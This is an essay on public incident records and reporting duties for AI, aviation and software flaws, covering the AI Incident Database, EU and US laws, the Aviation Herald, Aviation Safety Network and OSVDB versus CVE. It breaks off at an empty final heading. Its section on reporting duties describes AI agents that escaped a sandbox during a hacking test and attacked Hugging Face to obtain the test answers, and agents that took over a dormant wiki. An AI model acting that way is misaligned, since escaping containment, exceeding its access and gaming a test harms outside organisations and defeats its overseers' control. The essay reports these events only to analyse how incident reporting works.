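# Voluntary public records of AI failures, and what aviation and software security teach about keeping them

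## What is a voluntary incident record, and why does AI depend on such records?

A voluntary incident record is a public list of failures that someone maintains without a legal duty to do so. Aviation and software security have had such records for decades. Artificial intelligence has the AI Incident Database, a free website run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors collect news articles, court filings and other public documents about harm involving AI and sort them into numbered entries, one for each event.

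Some governments now require AI companies to report certain failures to an authority, but the public never reads most of those reports. In the spring of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own) took over a dormant German-language wiki. They stayed for two months and exchanged messages in roughly 18,000 posts. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers found them, not the company or the European regulator. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and has sent an incident report to the European Commission. A Commission spokesperson acknowledged the report but would not say when the company had sent it. The Commission has no duty to publish it. The public can look up only the researchers' account and the press coverage, and these become hard to find unless somebody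 files them.

### The basic terms

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim without judging whether every claim is true. They exclude events where the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, which is a weaker test than requiring the system to be at fault.

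Near harm is an event that would probably have caused harm if something outside the system had not stopped it. People in aviation call this a near miss. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, they usually exclude the event because the safeguard worked as designed. A danger that has not yet led to a specific event is an issue, or hazard.

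Here, a report is a source document, such as an article or a court filing. An incident record is the database's own entry for an event, and it can include many reports. A lawsuit filed over the event a year later adds a report to that record without increasing the number of incidents.

Others define "incident" differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and uses "hazard" for those that could plausibly lead to harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use that definition in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for any event that caused harm or could have. The robot that shuts itself down is an incident under the last definition, probably a hazard for the OECD, and usually not an incident for the AI Incident Database.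 As of July 2025, the field had no agreed definition.

### Four ways in which failures become known

Official investigations are the most thorough. After an air crash, a state body such as the US National Transportation Safety Board examines the wreckage and flight recorders, interviews witnesses and publishes its view of the cause. No body does this for AI in general. The closest equivalent in Europe is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on the most capable models and on some of the systems built from them. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 lets the office's staff enter premises, copy records and question employees when they inspect those systems, and requires the office to publish any decision in which it finds a breach. But the office examines whether a company obeyed the Act, which can be a different question from why a system failed.

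Under mandatory reporting, the law requires a company to tell an authority about certain events. The statute determines whether anyone else learns of them.

Confidential reporting relies on insiders who would rather not give their names in public. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers send accounts of what went wrong. CSUN's *ASRS Database Online* describes a public database that holds these accounts without identifying details, along with codes that expert analysts add for searching. Linda Connell, then the scheme's director, told InvestigateWest some years ago that people confess their mistakes to NASA because the agency understands aviation and has no power to punish them. Filing a report also usually spares a pilot or controller a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses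 them. The scheme's weak point was labour. About ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days, but only a fifth of the reports were fully processed and added to the public database.

Britain's Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) does similar work for aviation and shipping. CHIRP's *What we do* describes a charity that took its present form in November 1996, with a small part-time central team and contractors who handle much of the detail. The Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, funds the aviation side through a grant. CHIRP also takes each problem up with the organisation concerned, so it is partly a go-between as well as a record.

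Chroniclers work from public information, so they can cover any company in any country without legal powers or inside sources. However, they cannot compel anyone to disclose evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that voluntary AI databases usually lack the evidence that would explain a failure by an AI agent, such as its activity logs or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). A chronicle can therefore often establish that something happened and to whom, but much less often why. When investigators publish findings or companies publish their own accounts, chroniclers can use them to help explain why.

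No law requires chroniclers, whether people or organisations, to keep their records. Some are unpaid amateurs. Others run small companies, such as the Aviation Herald, a news site on air accidents and incidents, or draw a salary from an institute. The OECD keeps its own AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the US government funds Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the programme that gives publicly known security flaws their shared reference numbers.

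### Records that others build on

A record becomes infrastructure when other people start to build on it. For example, a software maker, a customer and a researcher who cite the same CVE identifier know that they mean the same flaw. The AI Incident Database numbers its events for the same reason. When its editors merge two entries, they redirect the retired number to the surviving one so that old citations still work.

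The data in a public incident record matter as much as the numbers drawn from them, and they are much easier to build on when researchers can download them all at once. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They could run a language model over the AI Incident Database because its complete contents can be downloaded. The OECD's monitor, also public, provides at most 100 results at a time, so they had to repeat the search for different dates and combine the results.

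Definitions that a voluntary record adopts for its own convenience can also end up in other people's reporting forms. When the European Commission drafted guidance on one of the AI Act's reporting duties, it sought alignment with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The AI Incident Database's editors had by then spent seven years advising researchers, companies and governments that wanted incident databases of their own, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

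### What the law makes companies report

The table lists the main duties in the European Union, California and New York as of December 2026. The AI Act's word for the developer of a model or system is "provider".

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
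| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems that it supervises | In practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State authorities | 2027 |

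The Act uses the label "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). That phrase doesn't specify a number of days, but a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, TNW reports. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

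Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment or in medical devices, but it most likely binds nobody until December 2027. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that everything the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not postpone took effect on that date, and the law did not postpone Article 73. But the article binds only the developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk now start later. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover.

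Even then it will miss a good deal, because the amended text exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also divides the reports between recipients. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office will receive reports on systems under its exclusive supervision, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office must then pass the information to a national authority.

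None of these laws requires anyone to publish the individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues observe that European reports go to different parts of the EU system, where nobody has a mandate to combine them, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 2027.

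The table does not list every law in the world. In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues could name only the EU, California and New York as jurisdictions with a reporting duty specific to AI, but that list was too short. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* had already counted China alongside the EU as of July 2025, and by July 2026 lawyers were discussing an Illinois law, SB 315, together with the California and New York laws.

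### Where the duties run out

An incident in 2026 tested these laws early. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the intruders were its own models. During an internal test of hacking skill, the models had escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

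In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether the American laws obliged OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories. Three require actual harm, and the highest threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or damage above a billion dollars. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk.

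Nobody could tell from the public facts whether OpenAI's models had hidden what they were doing. The test was aimed at hacking skill, not deception, so the second condition was arguably met. The third was the hardest to meet, since the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not apply. They seem right to complain that, as the laws are drafted, a company would often need the results of an investigation to know whether it had to report, even though the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. Where the duty to report does apply, a company can satisfy it with little more than a date and a short summary.

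European law reached further, but only just. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) judge that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One difficulty is that Article 55 applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the case raised the same doubt about whether the rules cover models still in testing.

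The Act also does not make clear how serious an event must be before it has to be reported. In the wiki case, the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied, but OpenAI filed a report anyway. It filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests it did not trust the reports it had received to be complete.

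These failures happened at the most closely watched companies in the field, but most harm from AI is more ordinary. A wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match, or a fraud with a cloned voice, falls far below the American thresholds. Article 73 will cover the wrongful arrest only from December 2027, if at all. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the law leaves "the vast majority of global AI deployments outside any incident reporting framework". Lacking a better source, they use databases built from news reports, which now hold thousands of incidents and which they call the primary record of AI harm.

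Those databases fill only part of the gap, because they record a fraction of the harm and are skewed towards dramatic events covered in English. A failure inside a company that nobody discloses or discovers will reach neither regulators nor the databases. Companies also have some reason to keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena note that while disclosure is voluntary, firms that disclose invite more scrutiny than those that don't. The new statutes probably won't make the databases unnecessary soon, since Mengesha and colleagues think it unlikely that current and coming regimes will add much to public incident data.

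## How have independent aviation sites kept up their coverage?

The Aviation Herald depends heavily on Simon Hradecky, an Austrian software developer who launched the website on 12 May 2008 to report accidents and incidents in commercial aviation and still runs it. Like the AI Incident Database, it is a public record with no official standing, but Hradecky writes his own news articles, while the AI database's editors mostly file articles written by others.

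By his own figures, the site had just over 1,000 readers in its first month and more than 100,000 after eight months. By May 2018 it had about 3.5 million visitors a month. He had published more than 25,000 items by January 2020, or nearly six a day since the launch. Some cover events from before the launch, as far back as June 1999, because he had been collecting cases since 1995. News organisations came to rely on him, and in 2016 Reuters called the Herald "a respected independent website monitoring air accidents".

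Hradecky keeps the job manageable by limiting what he covers. The site covers commercial aircraft with at least 19 seats, which excludes almost all private and sport flying. He requires at least one official source, such as a transport ministry, or two independent unofficial ones, such as mechanics, before he publishes an event.

Each article goes under one of five headings. "Crash" is for events that killed several people or caused catastrophic damage, "accident" is for those that caused injury, death or extensive damage, and "incident" is for those that caused none of these. "News" is for other events, and "report" is for an official investigation into an event the site did not cover when it happened. Hradecky also updates old articles, sometimes years later, with what investigators have found. Readers can sort articles by the date of the event or of the latest update.

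### What the sites work from

Hradecky's article about Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 shows how he builds up an entry. On 25 December 2024, an Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, in Russia, lost its flight controls near its destination, crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died. The subscription site AeroInside, which republishes Hradecky's articles under licence, carries the text as it stood in October 2025 under the title *Azerbaijan E190 near Aktau on Dec 25th 2024*.

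Hradecky wrote a short summary of the crash and listed below it what ministries, prosecutors and the airline announced in the first hours. Kazakhstan's transport ministry reported 32 survivors and four bodies. The country's deputy prime minister later reported 29 people in hospital and 38 dead. Hradecky kept both sets of figures and continued to add dated statements below them. On 27 December the airline said that something outside the aircraft had damaged it. Russia's president apologised on 28 December, and on 29 December Azerbaijan's president said Russia had shot the aircraft down unintentionally. Readers can see what officials claimed each day and how their accounts changed.

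Official investigators supply the best material. They are supposed to issue a first report within 30 days under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation. The airlines' trade association reminded Kazakhstan of the deadline in a statement that Hradecky quotes. The Kazakh investigators took 41 days, publishing their report in Russian on 4 February 2025. It describes the failure almost second by second. The cockpit voice recorder picked up a boom, and the autopilot disconnected immediately. Within about 16 seconds the aircraft had lost nearly all the hydraulic pressure that moves its control surfaces. The pilots then steered with engine thrust alone for more than an hour. Investigators found holes, some of them rectangular, in the tail, left wing and left engine, and many foreign objects inside the aircraft.

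Hradecky took all of this from the report, which he summarised in English and attached to an article that readers already knew where to find. One person can do this useful work only because a treaty obliges governments to investigate and publish.

Aircraft registrations make it much easier to match accounts of the same event. The Embraer's registration, 4K-AZ65, identified one particular aircraft. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ-190AR 4K-AZ65, Wednesday 25 December 2024* gives the same registration and adds the manufacturer's serial number and the year of construction, 2013. A researcher can therefore combine the two entries without guessing whether they concern the same crash.

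Most airliners broadcast their position by radio, and tracking sites collect the signals and put them on public maps, which helps show where an aircraft went. In this case, someone had been jamming GPS signals in the region and transmitting false ones, so Hradecky warned readers that the recorded path was unreliable.

He also includes the coded weather reports that airports issue, often every half-hour. Those for Grozny record mist and low cloud around the time of the failed approaches. At Aktau, visibility was at least ten kilometres when the aircraft came down. Azerbaijan's president had at first said that bad weather forced the aircraft to divert. Anyone who reads the codes can see that the weather might explain the trouble landing at Grozny but not the crash at Aktau.

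Insiders can fill some of the remaining gaps. Their information is the hardest for readers to check because the site usually has to protect these sources. This became a problem when Hradecky covered a much older crash.

### Income, and a threat from Ryanair

Hradecky has several sources of income. He licenses articles to AeroInside, which lets visitors read a few for free and then asks them to subscribe. Readers also donate, and he has since added a book. The income was enough to pay for years of research into a single accident, though that is weak evidence of what the site earns in a normal year.

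A small publisher also has to worry about being sued. On 3 December 2012 Hradecky reported that a Ryanair Boeing 737 had descended below the minimum safe height while approaching Memmingen, in southern Germany, that September. German investigators had already classed the event as a serious incident and published an interim report. Ryanair threatened Hradecky with a defamation claim the day after his article appeared.

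Ryanair objected to critical comments that readers had left under the article. The Herald lets people comment without registering or giving an email address, so the airline would have had trouble finding the commenters, whereas Hradecky was much easier to find. He publicised the threat, German news outlets covered both the dispute and the landing, and Ryanair withdrew within about a week. It is unclear whether the publicity changed the airline's mind. The official report would have helped Hradecky defend his article but not the readers' comments, which he had to moderate on top of his other work.

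### The shoot-down he dismissed

Hradecky's coverage of Flight 8243 was wrong in its first days. On 26 December, the day after the crash, the Associated Press article *Russian air defense fire likely caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash, aviation experts say* (2024) gave the explanation that turned out to be right, but the Herald took a different view.

The evidence for this is AAIB's *Accident* (2024), a page that Mongolia's air accident investigators put on their website on 27 December. It credits nobody, but long stretches match Hradecky's text word for word, so it is almost certainly a copy of his article as it stood that day. One paragraph attributes talk of a shoot-down to "political and military agendas and propagandas", and objects that the people who blamed air defences had not identified whether the attack happened at Grozny or Makhachkala.

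That objection was weak, because investigators can find shrapnel damage before they know where the aircraft was hit. The paragraph also cited no source for the "agendas", though the site's reputation rested on its sourcing. Experts criticised the coverage in the Austrian aviation press the same day.

By October 2025 AeroInside's headline ended with the words "after being shot at", and the paragraph about propaganda was gone. Hradecky had added the preliminary report and an admission by Russia's president that two Russian missiles had exploded beside the aircraft. He had corrected the article in substance, but the licensed copy has no note that he once dismissed the explanation he now gives. He removed his own mistake but kept the ministry's wrong count of survivors and the president's remark about the weather.

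A silent correction also leaves copies unchanged. The Mongolian page still has the old paragraph, and anyone who finds it there will reasonably assume it is the view of a government's accident investigators.

The category is also questionable. Hradecky counts any accident that kills several people as a crash, but the licensed copy still lists Flight 8243 as an "accident", so a reader who searched only for crashes could miss it. This is probably an oversight that a second editor might have caught.

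### Germanwings Flight 9525

The argument over Germanwings did more damage to Hradecky's reputation. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The French safety investigators, the BEA, concluded that the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flown the plane into a mountain. On 14 March 2025, Hradecky published a long article on the Herald that rejected that conclusion.

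According to his account, also available as AeroInside's *Germanwings A320 near Barcelonnette on Mar 24th 2015*, by 2020 he had obtained about 16,000 pages of files from prosecutors in Düsseldorf and 5,000 from the investigating court in Marseille. He bought two flight control units, the panels on which A320 pilots set a target altitude, speed and heading. Then he spent months trying to reproduce the recorded events, first on the panels and later in a flight simulator.

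Hradecky's main technical argument concerns the target altitude, which changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet just before the final descent. On the earlier flight to Barcelona, it had also jumped several times, including from 100 feet to 21,000 and from 100 feet to 25,000. Investigators believed that Lubitz had been rehearsing. Hradecky argues that nobody could turn the knob that far within a second and stop at exactly the right figure. He found that a technical fault could produce the same jumps without anyone touching the panel, and concluded that such a fault had caused the descent.

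A fault alone would not explain why the pilot in the cockpit did nothing, so Hradecky argues that this pilot lost consciousness within seconds of the other one leaving. The voice recorder captured steady breathing, at 26 breaths a minute, and none of the clicks that the altitude knob had made earlier in the flight. Citing "information out of Germanwings", Hradecky says the other pilot couldn't get back in because the keypad on the cockpit door was broken.

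He also doubts that Lubitz was the pilot who stayed in the cockpit. On an A320, he writes, channel 1 of the voice recorder always records the captain's seat and channel 2 the co-pilot's. In the transcript, the person on channel 2 says he is leaving and the person on channel 1 takes over the radio. The French police had assigned the channels the other way round, partly from the strength of the two men's voices. If Hradecky is right about the wiring and both men were in their usual seats, the captain was alone at the controls.

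Some of his complaints about the investigation are reasonable whether or not his theory is true. A Marseille prosecutor publicly blamed Lubitz only about 49 hours after the crash. Christoph Kumpa, the prosecutor in Düsseldorf, confirmed in writing that he had assessed Lubitz's medical records himself, without an expert. He said that he had long experience of such cases and that German law did not require a psychiatric report on a dead man's criminal responsibility. According to Hradecky, the BEA also published less of the underlying data than usual, which made its conclusion harder for outsiders to check.

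Critics disputed Hradecky's theory as well as his procedure. Patrick Huber, an Austrian aviation author, published a video in which the altitude setting goes from 38,000 feet to 100 within a second, which Hradecky had treated as impossible by hand. The video addresses only part of Hradecky's case, because 100 feet is the lowest setting on the panel. A pilot can reach it by spinning the knob without aiming, but must stop the knob precisely to select 21,000 or 25,000 feet. David Haße, who edits the German site airliners.de, argued that Hradecky contradicted himself. Kumpa maintained that there was no doubt about Lubitz's responsibility.

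Several of the best objections came from the Herald's own readers. Austrian Wings' *Auf dem Niveau von Leugnern der Mondlandung* (2025) collects their comments under a headline that compares the theory with denial of the moon landings. One reader pointed out that the official report records several changes of the selected speed during the descent and, about a minute before impact, a movement of the right-hand sidestick, the lever that steers the aircraft. Hradecky had shown that a faulty panel could alter the speed setting, but the sidestick is a separate control, so a panel fault does not explain its movement. If that reading of the official report is right, the claim that nobody acted in the cockpit is very doubtful.

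The reader also cited antidepressants found in Lubitz's remains and his internet searches about suicide and the cockpit door. Another reader found no keypad fault in the maintenance history the BEA had published. As Hradecky presents it, the keypad claim has one unnamed, unofficial source, though he would normally require two before reporting a bird strike.

Hradecky calculates that a person had less than one chance in 370,400 of making all the recorded altitude changes in step with the flight recorder's sampling, and he puts the probability of a technical fault at 99.999%. The second figure does not follow from the first. Even if he is right that a person would very rarely produce this pattern, his alternative requires a rare fault, a pilot who collapses at almost the same moment and a door code that doesn't work. The comparison has to include the chance of all three happening together,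 as well as how often pilots crash on purpose. Readers noticed that he had not calculated this.

Both sides can be right on one smaller point. Hradecky objects that investigators never played the cockpit recording to either pilot's family to identify the voices. Austrian Wings replies that the authorities offered Lubitz's family an appointment to hear it and that the family cancelled at short notice.

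Hradecky admits that he never had access to the original recordings and cannot name the most probable cause with certainty, but the same article claims that the files rule out any human action as the cause. On the evidence he offers, the official explanation remains much more likely. In October 2026, a court in Braunschweig rejected a claim for damages by victims' relatives, and the German aviation site aero.de, in *Germanwings-Prozess* (2026), still described the crash as the co-pilot's deliberate act. The relatives wanted to know whether anyone could have prevented the crash, so the ruling does not settle whether Hradecky's theory is right.

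### What a single editor can and cannot do

Hradecky could spend seven years on a closed case because he didn't need anyone's permission to use the Herald's income. Most newsrooms would not have let a reporter spend that long on one. He got through 21,000 pages of files with the same persistence that keeps his ordinary articles up to date. If the investigators had made a serious mistake, someone like him might have found it. AVweb took his demand for a new investigation seriously enough to report it in *Reopening Of Germanwings Investigation Urged*.

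Nobody could stop him from publishing, either. He asked others to check the work, including an Airbus captain, a retired government investigator and an investigator at another country's accident authority, but they could only advise him. By his account they found it sound, and a lawyer for the victims' families called it convincing. He chose most of the reviewers himself, though, and the article does not name them.

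The Herald's rule on sources did not prevent this, because it governs which events get in, not what the editor concludes from the documents. Most of the Germanwings article rests on official files, so it arguably satisfies the rule. The theory appeared in the same place and format as the routine incident reports. A second editor might have insisted on publishing it somewhere else, or at least on labelling it as opinion. Hradecky began the article with a line about condemnation before investigation, which he credited to Albert Einstein, and ended it with links to buy his own book.

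Hradecky described the 714-page book as a way to recover what he and his company had spent. A reader who defended him in AVweb's forum accepted this, and added that he didn't need clickbait because ordinary incidents gave him plenty to write about. That seems fair, but he now had a financial reason to stand by the theory, and he also decided whether the Herald should correct it.

Several readers wrote that they had trusted the site because they thought it published only facts. One mentioned the "recent shoot down incident" as an earlier warning and was considering ending their donations. Austrian Wings, the source for these comments, was hostile to the site. It set out to print negative comments and printed several of them twice, once in English and once with a German translation, so its collection cannot show how many readers left. The Herald survived, and Hradecky was still updating the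 Azerbaijan article seven months later. Dissatisfied readers had no board or second editor to appeal to, so they could do little except complain in the comments, stop paying or go elsewhere.

### A hobby that found a host

The Aviation Safety Network also began as a hobby, in the 1980s, and went online in 1996. It later became a service of the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation in Virginia. Such a host can find new staff when the founder wants to stop, which the Herald may not be able to do.

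The network has also divided the work differently, between an edited accident database and an open one. The edited database holds more than 23,000 accidents since 1919 and takes most of its information from official bodies. It covers airliners built to carry 12 or more passengers, corporate jets and military transports. Users can submit entries to the open database, called the Wikibase, which has more than 258,000 accidents, including all those in the edited database.

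The Wikibase is therefore about eleven times as large. Much of the difference comes from its wider scope, which includes light aircraft, helicopters, gliders, hot-air balloons and drones. Aviation Safety Network entries go back to 1905. Few official bodies publish a full report on every bad glider landing, but volunteers can at least record that it happened. The network also maintains a separate collection of more than 15,000 drone sightings and near-collisions, which comes mainly from official sources and is updated at least four times a year.

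The network has less control over quality because it accepts information from users. Its entry for Flight 8243 begins with a notice that users supplied the information and that neither the network nor the foundation takes responsibility for its accuracy, so readers have to check it themselves. The network also keeps a smaller, edited collection, which lets people choose between wide coverage and stronger sourcing. Hradecky, by contrast, offers both kinds of material under one name.

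The two sites also classify that crash differently. The Aviation Safety Network entry calls it "unlawful interference", while the licensed copy of the Herald's article still has "accident". Both list the same aircraft and 38 deaths, but whether a researcher counting only accidents would include the crash depends on which site they used.

The Herald still has an advantage in covering minor events involving airliners. The network describes its edited database as a record of accidents and hijackings, whereas Hradecky also covers bird strikes, cabin fumes and landing gear that appears unsafe, even when nobody is hurt. These events are among the most likely to show a danger before it kills someone. They are also numerous and seldom attract much attention, so keeping a record of them takes somebody willing to look for them every day.

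## Why did a volunteer vulnerability database close while CVE lasted?

People need to look for security flaws in software every day, as they do for bird strikes and cabin fumes. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private files or take over a machine. Most never lead to an attack, so a vulnerability database is mainly a list of hazards. A hospital can compare the list with the programs on its computers to see what needs repair.

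The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database has run on US government money since 1999. Volunteers announced the Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) in 2002. For a time it listed many more flaws than CVE, but it closed in April 2016.

### Making an entry

An entry usually starts when a researcher describes a flaw on a mailing list, or when the software's maker publishes a warning along with a fix. An editor checks that the flaw isn't already in the database under another description, then gives it a number. The editor also records which versions of the product have the flaw, what an attacker could do with it, whether a fix exists and how severe the flaw is, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone has to return to the entry if the maker later disputes the flaw or releases a fix.

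At OSVDB, moderators spotted new flaws and numbered them, contributors gathered the details from the web, and a moderator checked each entry before publication. Numbering a flaw is quick, but most of the work is filling in the details and keeping them current.

### OSVDB's volunteers and customers

OSVDB began with a worry about who would own the data. In Network World's *Open-source vulnerabilities database shuts down*, HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit, said that he and several others feared for an existing database, Bugtraq, after the security company Symantec bought its owner. Moore announced OSVDB on 1 August 2002 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The founders argued about who should fund it and how to build it, and then mostly gave up.

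About a year later Jake Kouns and Chris Sullo took over, and they soon recruited Brian Martin. Martin, who blogs under the name jericho, gives the fullest account of the project in *OSVDB, FIN, and Lessons Learned* (2020). The database opened to the public on 31 March 2004. Within days the news site Slashdot linked to it, and the server went down 18 minutes later. That April the team set up a non-profit, the Open Security Foundation, to keep the project going.

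The team hoped that security professionals would each give 15 minutes a week. A thousand of them would have supplied 250 hours, roughly the work of six full-time editors. Instead, for about five years, Martin and another volunteer, known as Lyger, did more than 95% of the importing and editing. Now and then somebody new signed up, then disappeared a week later. Martin and Lyger could easily keep up with the flaws CVE listed, and they added others it had missed, but they could not fill in all the details to their own standard.

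Martin is less reliable on how much outside volunteers did. He puts their share of the data at 0.001% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even the larger figure would be only about ten entries in 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with Moore's memory that several security people contributed heavily. Martin was plainly angry when he wrote this, and the percentages are probably best read as a complaint rather than an estimate.

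Money was also hard to find. Companies did not want to sponsor a database that needed improvement, and the team could not improve it without sponsors. At least one advertiser left because security professionals did not click on its ads. When the foundation ran short of money, its officers paid for hosting and programming themselves.

After releasing a new version in December 2007, the team changed "Open Source" in the name to "Open Sourced" and introduced a licence. Individuals could still use the data for free, even at work, but companies that built it into their products had to pay. Hardly any paid, and many ran scrapers, programs that copy a website page by page, and put the results into their own products. When the team caught a company doing this, it asked the company to contribute, buy a licence or stop. One firm, which by Martin's account was making considerable money from the data,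 offered $20. Potential customers openly asked him why they should pay for something they could scrape.

In February 2011 the foundation partnered with a company, Risk Based Security, which hired a team to enter the data and gave much of it back to the public site. From then on OSVDB no longer relied mainly on volunteers. It passed 100,000 entries by November 2013, over 20,000 more than CVE had.

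The company moved to a new data-entry system in May 2015, and the public site stopped receiving updates. Months later nobody had complained or asked why. Martin writes that people noticed outages but not the lack of new entries. By then the team also faced software faults it had no programmers to fix, failing hardware and an overpriced hosting contract. In April 2016 Martin announced the closure, writing that "the industry simply did not want to contribute and support such an effort" (quoted by Kovacs in *OSVDB Shut Down Permanently*). Some software makers had also threatened to sue over the listing of their products, though Kovacs describes the scraping as the bigger problem.

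### Moore's version

Moore thinks the leaders drove the community away. He called the database "ridiculously complete" and credited Kouns with publicising it. But he says Kouns threatened to close the project about once a year and remarked that hiring cheap editors overseas was better than working with the security community. According to Network World's interview, Kouns also founded Risk Based Security, which held an exclusive licence to the foundation's data. In his account, Martin calls the deal a partnership but doesn't mention that Kouns had a role in both organisations.

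OSVDB's team gradually made its data harder to get. It put the bulk downloads behind a login, then removed them, and later added captchas to stop scrapers. When OSVDB closed, several people objected online that it had never really been open. One pointed out that anyone could download all of CVE, while OSVDB's API allowed ten queries a day, and another called OSVDB a business.

The order of events partly supports Martin, because the shortage of volunteers came before most of the restrictions. Moore says it was clear by about 2005 that OSVDB would not stay open, but in June 2008 the project still offered the complete database in four formats and promised that people could reuse it freely. By then, two people had been doing nearly all the work for years.

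But the restrictions probably made the shortage of volunteers permanent. Few people will volunteer to improve data that a company sells, and users who ran into the captchas and query limits may have left long before 2015. The months without complaint are good evidence that the public site had few devoted users by the end, but weaker evidence that the security industry had never valued it.

Moore said the closure left dozens of security products, including Metasploit, citing OSVDB numbers that led to a dead website. Many flaws had no other number, and the licence made it illegal for anyone to host a copy. Martin replied that the underlying facts were still public elsewhere, which was true but did not help anyone who had only an OSVDB number. After the announcement, several people offered money. An employee of one firm that had built the numbers into its products suggested that "maybe we should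 have paid or something".

Risk Based Security kept the database and went on selling access to it. What ended in 2016 was the free version.

### How CVE divides the work

CVE's founders set out to do much less. A CVE record needs little more than a number, a short description, the product affected and a link to a source. CVE-2014-0160, for example, is the number for the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. Readers can use the number to look up a severity score, a full list of affected versions or repair advice elsewhere.

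MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under contract to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CERT-EU's *CVE* explains that MITRE relies on a network of CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations that may assign identifiers to flaws. Many are software makers that cover their own products. Others, such as the Linux company Red Hat, also number flaws in code they did not write.

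A software maker knows its own code and would rather describe a flaw itself than leave that to a stranger. OSVDB asked professionals to spend their time on other companies' products and offered them little in return. Letting makers write their own entries does give them the chance to play down a flaw or delay listing it, which an independent editor would have less reason to do.

CVE also gives all its data away, and CISA calls free and open access a core principle of the programme. A company that copies the whole catalogue into a commercial product takes no income from CVE, because CVE sells nothing, and the copying spreads CVE numbers to more users. The same kind of copying deprived OSVDB of the only income its leaders could identify.

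CVE outlasted OSVDB without being the better catalogue. Martin complained that around 2016 the government was spending over $1.5 million a year on CVE and a related project, more than three times what Risk Based Security spent, while CVE covered fewer than half as many flaws. That comparison needs some caution because Martin was defending a rival product, but OSVDB was also ahead of CVE in 2013.

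### The scare of April 2025

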